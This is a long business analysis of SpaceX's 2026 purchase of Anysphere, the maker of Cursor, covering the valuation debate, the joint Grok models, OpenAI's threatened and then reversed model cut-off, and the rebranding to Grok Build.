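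But SpaceX paid in new shares and took no money from either business. It gave up the chance to sell those shares to investors for cash. It had just raised about $86 billion that way, and selling another $60 billion so soon would probably have pushed the share price down. So Granda's comparison is fair in principle, but SpaceX might not have been able to raise the full $60 billion for its other projects.

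Granda also warned that the purchase could damage Cursor, because he expected SpaceX to push users toward Grok and away from other companies' models. This proved to be his most accurate prediction when OpenAI decided in August to withdraw its models. Despite the risk he saw, he called the price "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool that was doing so well with businesses.

Other critics objected to the dilution of SpaceX's shareholders. Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, estimated the dilution at about 3.5% before the listing, and CNBC gave 3.4%. Both estimates were about right. Based on the October share count in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), an investor who had owned 1% of SpaceX would own about 0.97% after all the staff awards turned into shares.

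Tully was more worried that SpaceX would use its shares, which he thought might be "vastly overvalued", to buy other businesses whose value also rested on hope, perhaps including Tesla. Daring Fireball's *SpaceX, Newly Public, to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) called the payment "funny-money stock".

If SpaceX's shares were overvalued, however, its existing shareholders got a bargain, and Anysphere's owners received less than $60 billion in value. Morningstar put the fair value of a SpaceX share at $62. At that price, the roughly 465 million shares and awards that SpaceX provided were worth about $29 billion, or seven times Anysphere's annualized revenue.

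Musk's voting control meant nobody else could stop him from buying Anysphere. Granda told Lazarus that this control "removes the last bit of friction" and lets SpaceX move faster than any normal company of its size. As a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, who might have challenged the price.

Outside shareholders probably wouldn't have had a vote on the purchase anyway. Nasdaq generally requires a vote only when a company issues new shares equal to at least 20% of its existing stock, and this purchase involved far fewer. People who bought shares in the public offering could also read about the option in the prospectus. Musk's control matters more for SpaceX's future purchases, since shareholders who think it overpaid for Anysphere can't replace the board.

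### The case for

Defenders of the price mainly cited Anysphere's growth. Its revenue had been doubling every three or four months, so a price that looked high in April looked much lower relative to revenue by summer. If annualized revenue reached the $7 billion that some investors expected by the end of 2026, the price would be less than nine times that revenue.

The blogger marginpoints took this argument too far in *Cursor is a great restaurant* by applying SpaceX's valuation of more than 100 times revenue to Anysphere. That multiple reflects hopes for Starlink, Starship and data centres in orbit, and it doesn't automatically apply to a coding tool with thin margins. Anysphere had added $1 billion of annualized revenue since April, so the blogger concluded that it had already added $100 billion to SpaceX's value and paid for itself. By the same reasoning, Anysphere's $4 billion of revenue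 would have been worth $400 billion, but nobody had offered a sixth of that.

Matt Britzman, an analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown, told Reuters that Anysphere lacked the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic but had built "very impressive coding models relative to cost". SpaceX had plenty of compute but a weak coding model, so it made sense to buy a team that could do a lot with little hardware.

The investor Bill Ackman argued that the purchase "costs materially less in dilution because of SpaceX's high valuation". He was right in June, when Lazarus calculated that $60 billion came to about 312 million shares, or 2.4% of the company, at the 15 June closing price of $192.46. But most of that saving had disappeared by August, when a much lower share price determined the final number of shares.

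The purchase cost SpaceX's shareholders 3.4% of their company. Lazarus wrote that it had, in theory, cost Musk "almost nothing", because SpaceX's market value had risen by about $740 billion since the listing. But the shareholders would have had that gain without buying Anysphere.

Building a rival product would have cost SpaceX far less money. Anysphere had raised only about $3.4 billion in total and still had most of it in January. SpaceX could also have copied the free Microsoft code that Anysphere started from, and it already had its own coding agent.

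SpaceX could not have gained a million daily users, or signed contracts with most of America's largest companies, as quickly on its own. Claude Code had grown even faster than Cursor, but it had Anthropic's models to attract programmers. SpaceX had no comparable model, and every month it spent building one gave its competitors more time to sign up customers.

The price of saving that time was high but not absurd, given how much SpaceX was spending on AI. At its April to June 2026 pace, the AI unit's capital spending would reach $63 billion in a year, slightly more than the price of Anysphere. If buying Cursor made that investment even moderately more productive, the deal could be worth the dilution.

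In June Granda told Lazarus that SpaceX also had a defensive motive. Buying Anysphere with highly valued shares was an easy way "to ensure no rival owns it", he said, almost regardless of whether Composer ever became a leading model. The concern was reasonable, because OpenAI had considered buying Anysphere a year earlier. It explains why SpaceX might pay more than Anysphere's own earnings could justify, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any price.

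Morningstar's *SpaceX* calls the purchase "more or less value-neutral" because its analysts expected a better Grok and more revenue from businesses to roughly offset the dilution. They cut their estimate of a share's value from $63 to $62 but raised their best case from $154 to $169. That $15 increase in the best case is worth nearly $200 billion across about 13 billion shares, so on this view SpaceX paid a fair price for a small chance of a very large gain.

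### What happened to SpaceX's shares

SpaceX's shares rose sharply on 16 June, the day it announced the purchase, and peaked at $225. Two days later they were below $179, according to Roush, in *SpaceX Stock Drops 20% After Announcing $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*. The fall reduced the company's market value by about $620 billion.

The fall in SpaceX's market value, which headlines linked to Cursor, was ten times the price of Anysphere. Even if investors had decided that Anysphere was worthless, the purchase could have cost them only about $60 billion. They had also known about the option and its price since April. SpaceX had been public for less than a week, its shares had risen by two thirds from the offering price, and the wider US market was falling that week on fears of higher interest rates.

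Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the news. The investment bank Oppenheimer raised its price target for SpaceX shares from $190 to $250 after the announcement, according to Analytics Insight's *SpaceX Stock Drops After $60 Billion Cursor Deal*, and its analyst called the deal "beneficial for both sides". The new target was four times Morningstar's estimate of the shares' fair value.

The shares closed at $125.33 on 4 August, below the $135 offering price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They had risen 9.4% that day before SpaceX reported its first results as a public company, then fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, even though revenue beat expectations. Fortune reported that investors were worried about SpaceX's capital spending, which had reached $18.4 billion in a single quarter. That figure included no payments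 to Anysphere's shareholders.

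## What reasons did Anysphere's chief executive give for selling, and have they held up?

Michael Truell said very little about why he sold. On the day SpaceX announced the purchase, he wrote that he was excited to build "useful AI" with the company. Unsigned posts on Cursor's website said that SpaceX's GPUs would let Anysphere train stronger models and offer them for less. By the time the sale closed, the two companies had released two joint models, and the second matched a leading OpenAI model on a broad index. But Cursor nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of its new owner, new customers had to pay more to use Claude or GPT, and SpaceX dropped the Cursor name.

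### What the company said, from April to August

Until spring 2026, Anysphere seemed to intend to stay independent. In 2025, OpenAI considered buying it, and Anysphere raised $3.2 billion from investors. It was about to raise another $2 billion when SpaceX announced its option to buy the company on 21 April. Futurum's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026) describes that round as hours from closing.

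Anysphere published a post on Cursor's website the same day, titled "Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training". The company said that SpaceX's Colossus computing centre would let it "dramatically scale up the intelligence of our models", but did not mention that SpaceX could now buy the whole company. SpaceX disclosed that in its own announcement, 72 words long by Granda's count, but did not say whether other bidders could still come forward.

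The omission matters because Anysphere made its decision in April. Once it had signed the option agreement, only SpaceX could choose whether the sale went ahead. The only reason Anysphere gave publicly at the time was a shortage of compute, which was a reason for the training partnership but didn't explain why the partnership had to come with an option to buy the company.

On 16 June, Truell wrote on X that he was excited to be "joining forces with SpaceX to build useful AI" and that there was "lots to do together", according to The National (2026). The post describes a shared aim but gives no reason for selling. Executives tend to be careful about what they say while a merger is pending, so his brevity isn't strong evidence of anything.

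Anysphere gave its fullest explanation in another post on Cursor's website when the sale closed on 14 August. It said it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and could use it to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run, giving customers "more capable models at lower cost". It also promised to keep the work "familiar". Anysphere described the April partnership as the start of the acquisition process, which it had not done in April.

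Anysphere didn't discuss its losses, the sale price or competition from Claude Code in either post. It also didn't say whether customers would keep their choice of models or what would happen to the code they put into Cursor.

### The motives other people saw

Outsiders gave some reasons that Anysphere had left out. Asplund put competition first, since Anthropic and OpenAI were selling their own coding agents to the same programmers. He also compared the purchase to SpaceX's rocket business, where making most of its own parts had helped the company cut the cost of reaching orbit from about $10,000 per kilogram to about $100. With Cursor, SpaceX would own the chips, the models and the software that programmers use.

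For Anysphere, the equivalent saving would come from no longer paying Anthropic's profit margin on each request. This fits well with the company's stated reason for selling, which was to get compute to train its own models. It wanted its own models largely because it was buying the alternatives from competitors, and Windsurf's loss of Claude a year earlier had shown the risk of relying on them. The inferred motives therefore help explain why compute had become urgent.

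Anysphere may also have worried about losing staff, though no one there gave this as a reason for selling. SpaceX had hired former Cursor engineering leads before the April announcement, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* (2026). An independent Anysphere would have had to keep its engineers while a much larger company was recruiting them.

The price was another reason to sell. SpaceX offered about twice Anysphere's valuation in its last completed funding round, and investors who might have funded another were hesitating. Anysphere's directors would have had a duty to take such an offer seriously even if compute had been plentiful.

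### Did Anysphere get the compute?

Anysphere was using SpaceX's hardware before the sale. ABI Research (2026) describes the April agreement as a plan to train Composer 2.5 on Colossus, and IDC wrote in June that the two companies had already been training Composer there together. Anysphere never said where it trained Composer 2.5, and ABI and IDC may have relied on the same press report. But some joint training had clearly begun, because SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months".

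The phrase "largest fleet of GPUs in the world" makes Anysphere's share sound bigger than it was. SpaceX had leased a large part of that fleet to Anthropic and Google, and Anysphere had to share the rest with the people training and running Grok. But even a modest part of Colossus could have exceeded the tens of thousands of GPUs Anysphere had before.

SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 and launch Starmind, its first satellite for computing in orbit, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. This is only a plan so far, but if SpaceX built even a third of the 10 gigawatts on time, computing capacity would no longer be the obvious limit on Anysphere's models.

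### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anysphere called it "our most powerful model yet" and its first meant for work beyond programming. The model was available on every Cursor plan, but users in the European Union had to wait.

Musk said the model was "Opus-class" (comparable to Anthropic's large Claude models) but faster and cheaper. SpaceX's chart, published with the announcement, showed its model ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

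Grok 4.5 was also a change of direction for Anysphere. In the spring, the research lead for Composer 2 had said that the company cared only about software engineering inside Cursor, and he had hoped that the next Composer would be "our own model". The first big model Anysphere made with SpaceX was instead a general-purpose one under SpaceX's brand. In April Anysphere had written of scaling up "our models", but by July it was no longer clear whether the models were Anysphere's or SpaceX's.

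Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the sale closed. Anysphere said in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* that it had concentrated on long-running agents and on interactive and visual projects. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 61, according to tbreak (2026).

This is the best evidence that the partnership produced a stronger model. In April, Musk admitted that xAI's Grok was "currently behind in coding", and four months later a Grok model was level with one of OpenAI's best on the index. But the index combines nine benchmarks, so an equal total doesn't mean the two models were equally good at programming.

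A tie in this market also doesn't last long. In August, The Information published Kay's report *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, whose headline gave Musk's message to his new staff as "Grok Is Falling Behind". OpenAI was then preparing its next model, Astra. By early December, Grok Build was offering OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, so GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer the model to match.

Both joint models came out under the compute agreement, before SpaceX owned Anysphere. Their release supports Anysphere's case by showing that access to SpaceX's hardware and people was useful, but it also shows that the companies could do this work without a sale. If SpaceX had walked away in June, Anysphere would have received $10 billion and could have spent it on compute, though it had struggled to find large clusters at any price. Ownership added a guarantee that SpaceX wouldn't end the arrangement or give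 the capacity to a customer who paid more.

### Cheaper models, but for whom?

SpaceX priced Grok 4.6 starting at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The table uses that price and some others to show the cost, before discounts for stored input, of the earlier login-form task, in which an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The Composer prices date from May 2026 and the Claude and GPT prices from November.

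| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2.5, standard | $0.50 / $2.50 | 12.5 cents |
| Grok 4.6 | $2 / $6 | 46 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 50 cents |
| Composer 2.5, fast (the default) | $3 / $15 | 75 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.00 |

At list price, Grok 4.6 costs less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but only slightly less than GPT-6 Sol. The standard version of Composer 2.5, which Anysphere built on a free Chinese model, is much cheaper than all three. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job, so the gaps in actual cost could be wider or narrower.

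These are prices, but Anysphere's promise was partly about what the models cost to run, which SpaceX hasn't published. The prices may not reflect that cost, since SpaceX could sell Grok at a loss to win customers, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Code.

The value of a subscription depended on which model the customer wanted. Anysphere doubled the included use of Grok 4.6 for the first week, but by November, plans for new customers included only Anysphere's own models and the Grok models. Under the February 2026 plans, someone who used $20 of Claude a month paid $20. For the same amount of Claude, a new customer in November needed the $30 plan and $20 of prepaid credit, or $50 in all. The $30 plan also included an allowance of Grok and Composer, but this had value only for customers willing to use those models.

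The promise of better models at lower cost has therefore held up for customers who are happy with Grok or Composer. New customers who came for Claude are worse off. Anysphere would probably have had to stop subsidizing Claude under any owner, because reselling other companies' models had pushed its gross margin below zero. But the change fit Granda's prediction in April that SpaceX would steer users towards Grok.

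### OpenAI gives notice

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that this was the longest notice its contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but would get no new ones.

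OpenAI's reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies were now part of SpaceX. OpenAI added that as its models became more capable, it had to be surer of how customers used them, and it mentioned Astra in particular.

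OpenAI had no complaint about Anysphere. The two companies had worked together for nearly four years, and OpenAI said it had "enormous respect" for the Cursor team. OpenAI's startup fund had led Anysphere's seed round, so unless the fund had sold its stake, it had just become a shareholder in SpaceX.

OpenAI did not say which misuse it feared. It may have feared that SpaceX would train Grok on the text OpenAI's models produced in Cursor. All of that text passes through Cursor's software, and AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output.

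OpenAI also had less principled reasons to cut Cursor off. It sold a competing agent, Codex, and Musk had spent much of the year in court against OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left. He had sued for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and lost in May when a jury found that he had sued too late. But OpenAI had been supplying Cursor for more than a year while selling Codex, so the change of owner, rather than competition alone, explains the timing.

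The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which it could cancel after a "change of control", a change in who owns the company. Anysphere had agreed to that clause, so it must have known when it granted SpaceX the option that a sale would give OpenAI a way out. The sale may have reduced Anysphere's dependence on suppliers in the long run, but it made OpenAI a less reliable supplier almost at once.

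### The replies from Musk and Truell

Musk replied on X early the next morning that he "couldn't care less", and he called OpenAI's two most senior executives, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy". Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said his team was talking to OpenAI to resolve the problem (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Reuters).

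Truell also said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. If that is right, most users would hardly have noticed the loss, though a model's share of traffic doesn't measure spending or importance. If the figure included the constant small requests to Cursor's completion model, any outside model's share would look small. A developer might also use OpenAI's models for only one request in twenty, but for the hardest problems.

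The threat to Cursor's reputation was probably larger than the threat to its traffic, because a customer signing an annual contract in September couldn't be sure which companies' models Cursor would still offer at Christmas.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, and buying access directly from OpenAI at its standard prices. But Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's most convenient features needed models supplied through Cursor itself and would not work with a personal key.

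### The cut-off that never happened

OpenAI extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived. At the end of the month, its models were still available in Cursor with no new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier. SpaceX said it would offer the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra and the 6.2 version of Sol. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both teams. The agreement also strengthened protections around SpaceX's use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

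The mention of outputs fits the idea that OpenAI was worried about SpaceX training on them. OpenAI's return once it had better protection also suggests that its objection in August was more than a pretext for hurting a rival. Alternatively, OpenAI may have given notice as a bargaining move, using its right to cancel to get stricter terms or a better price. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

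SpaceX evidently did care, despite what Musk had written in August. Its Grok Build team announced the deal a few minutes before OpenAI did and said it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models".

Cursor never lost access to the OpenAI models it already had during the episode. It had eleven weeks' notice and then an extension, whereas Windsurf had less than a week's notice before it lost most of its Claude supply. The episode still caused three months of uncertainty. Futurum had warned in April that business customers faced roughly six months of uncertainty about Cursor's choice of models and its handling of data. That was slightly optimistic about the choice of models, since OpenAI's part took more than seven months to settle.

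### Anthropic and Google stay

Anthropic took the opposite course from OpenAI. Hours after the August notice, its co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the compute available for Claude models in Cursor.

Anthropic had cut off Windsurf a year earlier, but by August 2026 it was renting GPUs from SpaceX, which could end the contract at short notice. Cursor was also one of Anthropic's largest customers. If Cursor lost OpenAI's models, some of the work they did would go to Claude.

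So SpaceX's ownership seems to have protected Cursor's access to Claude while endangering its access to GPT. That protection depends on Anthropic still needing SpaceX's chips. Anthropic is unlikely to stay as generous if it finds enough computing capacity elsewhere and Grok begins to compete seriously for its customers.

Google's Gemini models also remained available. Google was in a similar position to Anthropic, as it leased computing capacity from SpaceX and had bought shares in Anysphere in 2025. When SpaceX renamed Cursor, it said Grok Build's terminal version would support models from Google and Anthropic and several open-weight models.

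In December, Cursor still offered models from every major provider its customers had used before the sale. SpaceX has not limited Cursor to Grok, as some had feared, but it has used prices to favour its own models, which affects what people use.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

The name Grok Build dates from shortly before the acquisition. xAI introduced a coding agent under that name on 14 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). It was an early test version for paying subscribers. SpaceX already held the option to buy Anysphere, so for a few months it offered a competitor to a product it was about to own.

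On 30 November SpaceX put both products under its own Grok Build name. Cursor's editor became the Grok Build desktop program. The terminal tool kept its interface, but SpaceX replaced the software underneath with Cursor's agent harness. This is a fairly strong sign that SpaceX thought its own coding agent was worse than Cursor's.

The company's X account said it had rewritten the program from scratch and made it three to ten times faster. 凤凰网 described a narrower change, in which SpaceX rewrote the Agents Window, the screen where users manage their coding agents, so that it no longer depended on the internals of VS Code. The new window responded about three times as fast, and users could run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. Switching between long conversations, which used to take several seconds, became almost instant.

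A small team of engineers, product managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to do the rewrite in weeks, though the company had expected it to take months. The new window was still in public testing at the start of December.

Dropping VS Code's internals is more significant than the speed. Cursor got a good text editor and a familiar look from Microsoft's code, but programmers who manage a hundred agents spend much less time editing text. The old editor is still available, but SpaceX put its effort into the part that replaces it.

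Little changed for existing users on the day. They kept their editor, their saved agent sessions and their access to other companies' models. From 7 December, people who call the agent from workplace programs such as Slack and GitHub have to address it as @Build instead of @Cursor. SpaceX also made it easier for programmers to switch from its competitors. The terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions started in Claude Code or Codex.

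Anysphere promised in August to keep the work familiar, and it has kept the software familiar, but the Cursor name lasted 108 days after the sale. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argued that developers had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used. The new name makes the program seem less neutral because Grok is one of those models.

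### Have customers stayed?

The best available evidence is revenue. Cursor brought in $608 million for SpaceX between the closing on 14 August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filings. That is about $12.7 million a day, or $4.6 billion a year at that rate. The $608 million was about 8% of the AI segment's revenue for the quarter.

Customers did not leave in large numbers after the sale. But $4.6 billion is only about 16% above the $4 billion annualized figure reported in June, and Anysphere's revenue had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, annualized revenue would have reached about $6.4 billion by early September, the middle of the 48-day period, and revenue for the period would have been roughly $840 million.

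Some of the possible explanations have nothing to do with SpaceX. The June figure came from unnamed sources and may have been too high. August is a slow month for many companies, and usage-based charges fall when programmers are on holiday. SpaceX would also leave out anything its own divisions paid for Cursor, since a company can't count sales to itself as revenue. Or growth may have slowed, because of competition from Claude Code and Codex or because some businesses waited to see what the new owner would do.

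OpenAI's notice probably explains little of the shortfall, because it came two weeks into the period and took no existing models away. Any effect on business customers would show up later, when their contracts came up for renewal.

If the slowdown is real, it bears on the motives outsiders saw in April. A company whose revenue had been doubling every four months, but was about to grow by only a sixth over a summer, had good reason to accept a price based on the faster pace. Truell and his co-founders couldn't have been certain of the slowdown when they signed the option agreement, but unlike outsiders, they could see the company's renewals and usage figures.

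### Whose code trains the models?

SpaceX, which develops Grok and has owned Cursor since August, hopes to improve Grok with data from Cursor. That is awkward for business customers, who let Cursor read codebases that may be among their most valuable secrets.

Anysphere had already trained Composer on its users' live sessions and their reactions to the agent's edits. Using similar data for Grok would be a small technical change, but it would matter more to customers because Grok is a general-purpose model that SpaceX also sells outside Cursor. Futurum had this in mind when it warned that data arrangements would be open to renegotiation after the April deal.

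OpenAI's new agreement protects what its models write during a coding session, but not the customer's own code. Customers have to protect that code through their settings and contracts. A large bank can insist on terms that forbid training and send auditors to check, but an individual subscriber on a $20 plan has to trust the company's policy, which the owner can revise.

SpaceX may soon have access to more customer code. Its product line now includes Grok Origin, a service for storing code that AI agents work on. An editor has to read a codebase to be useful, but a storage service holds all of it, including its history.
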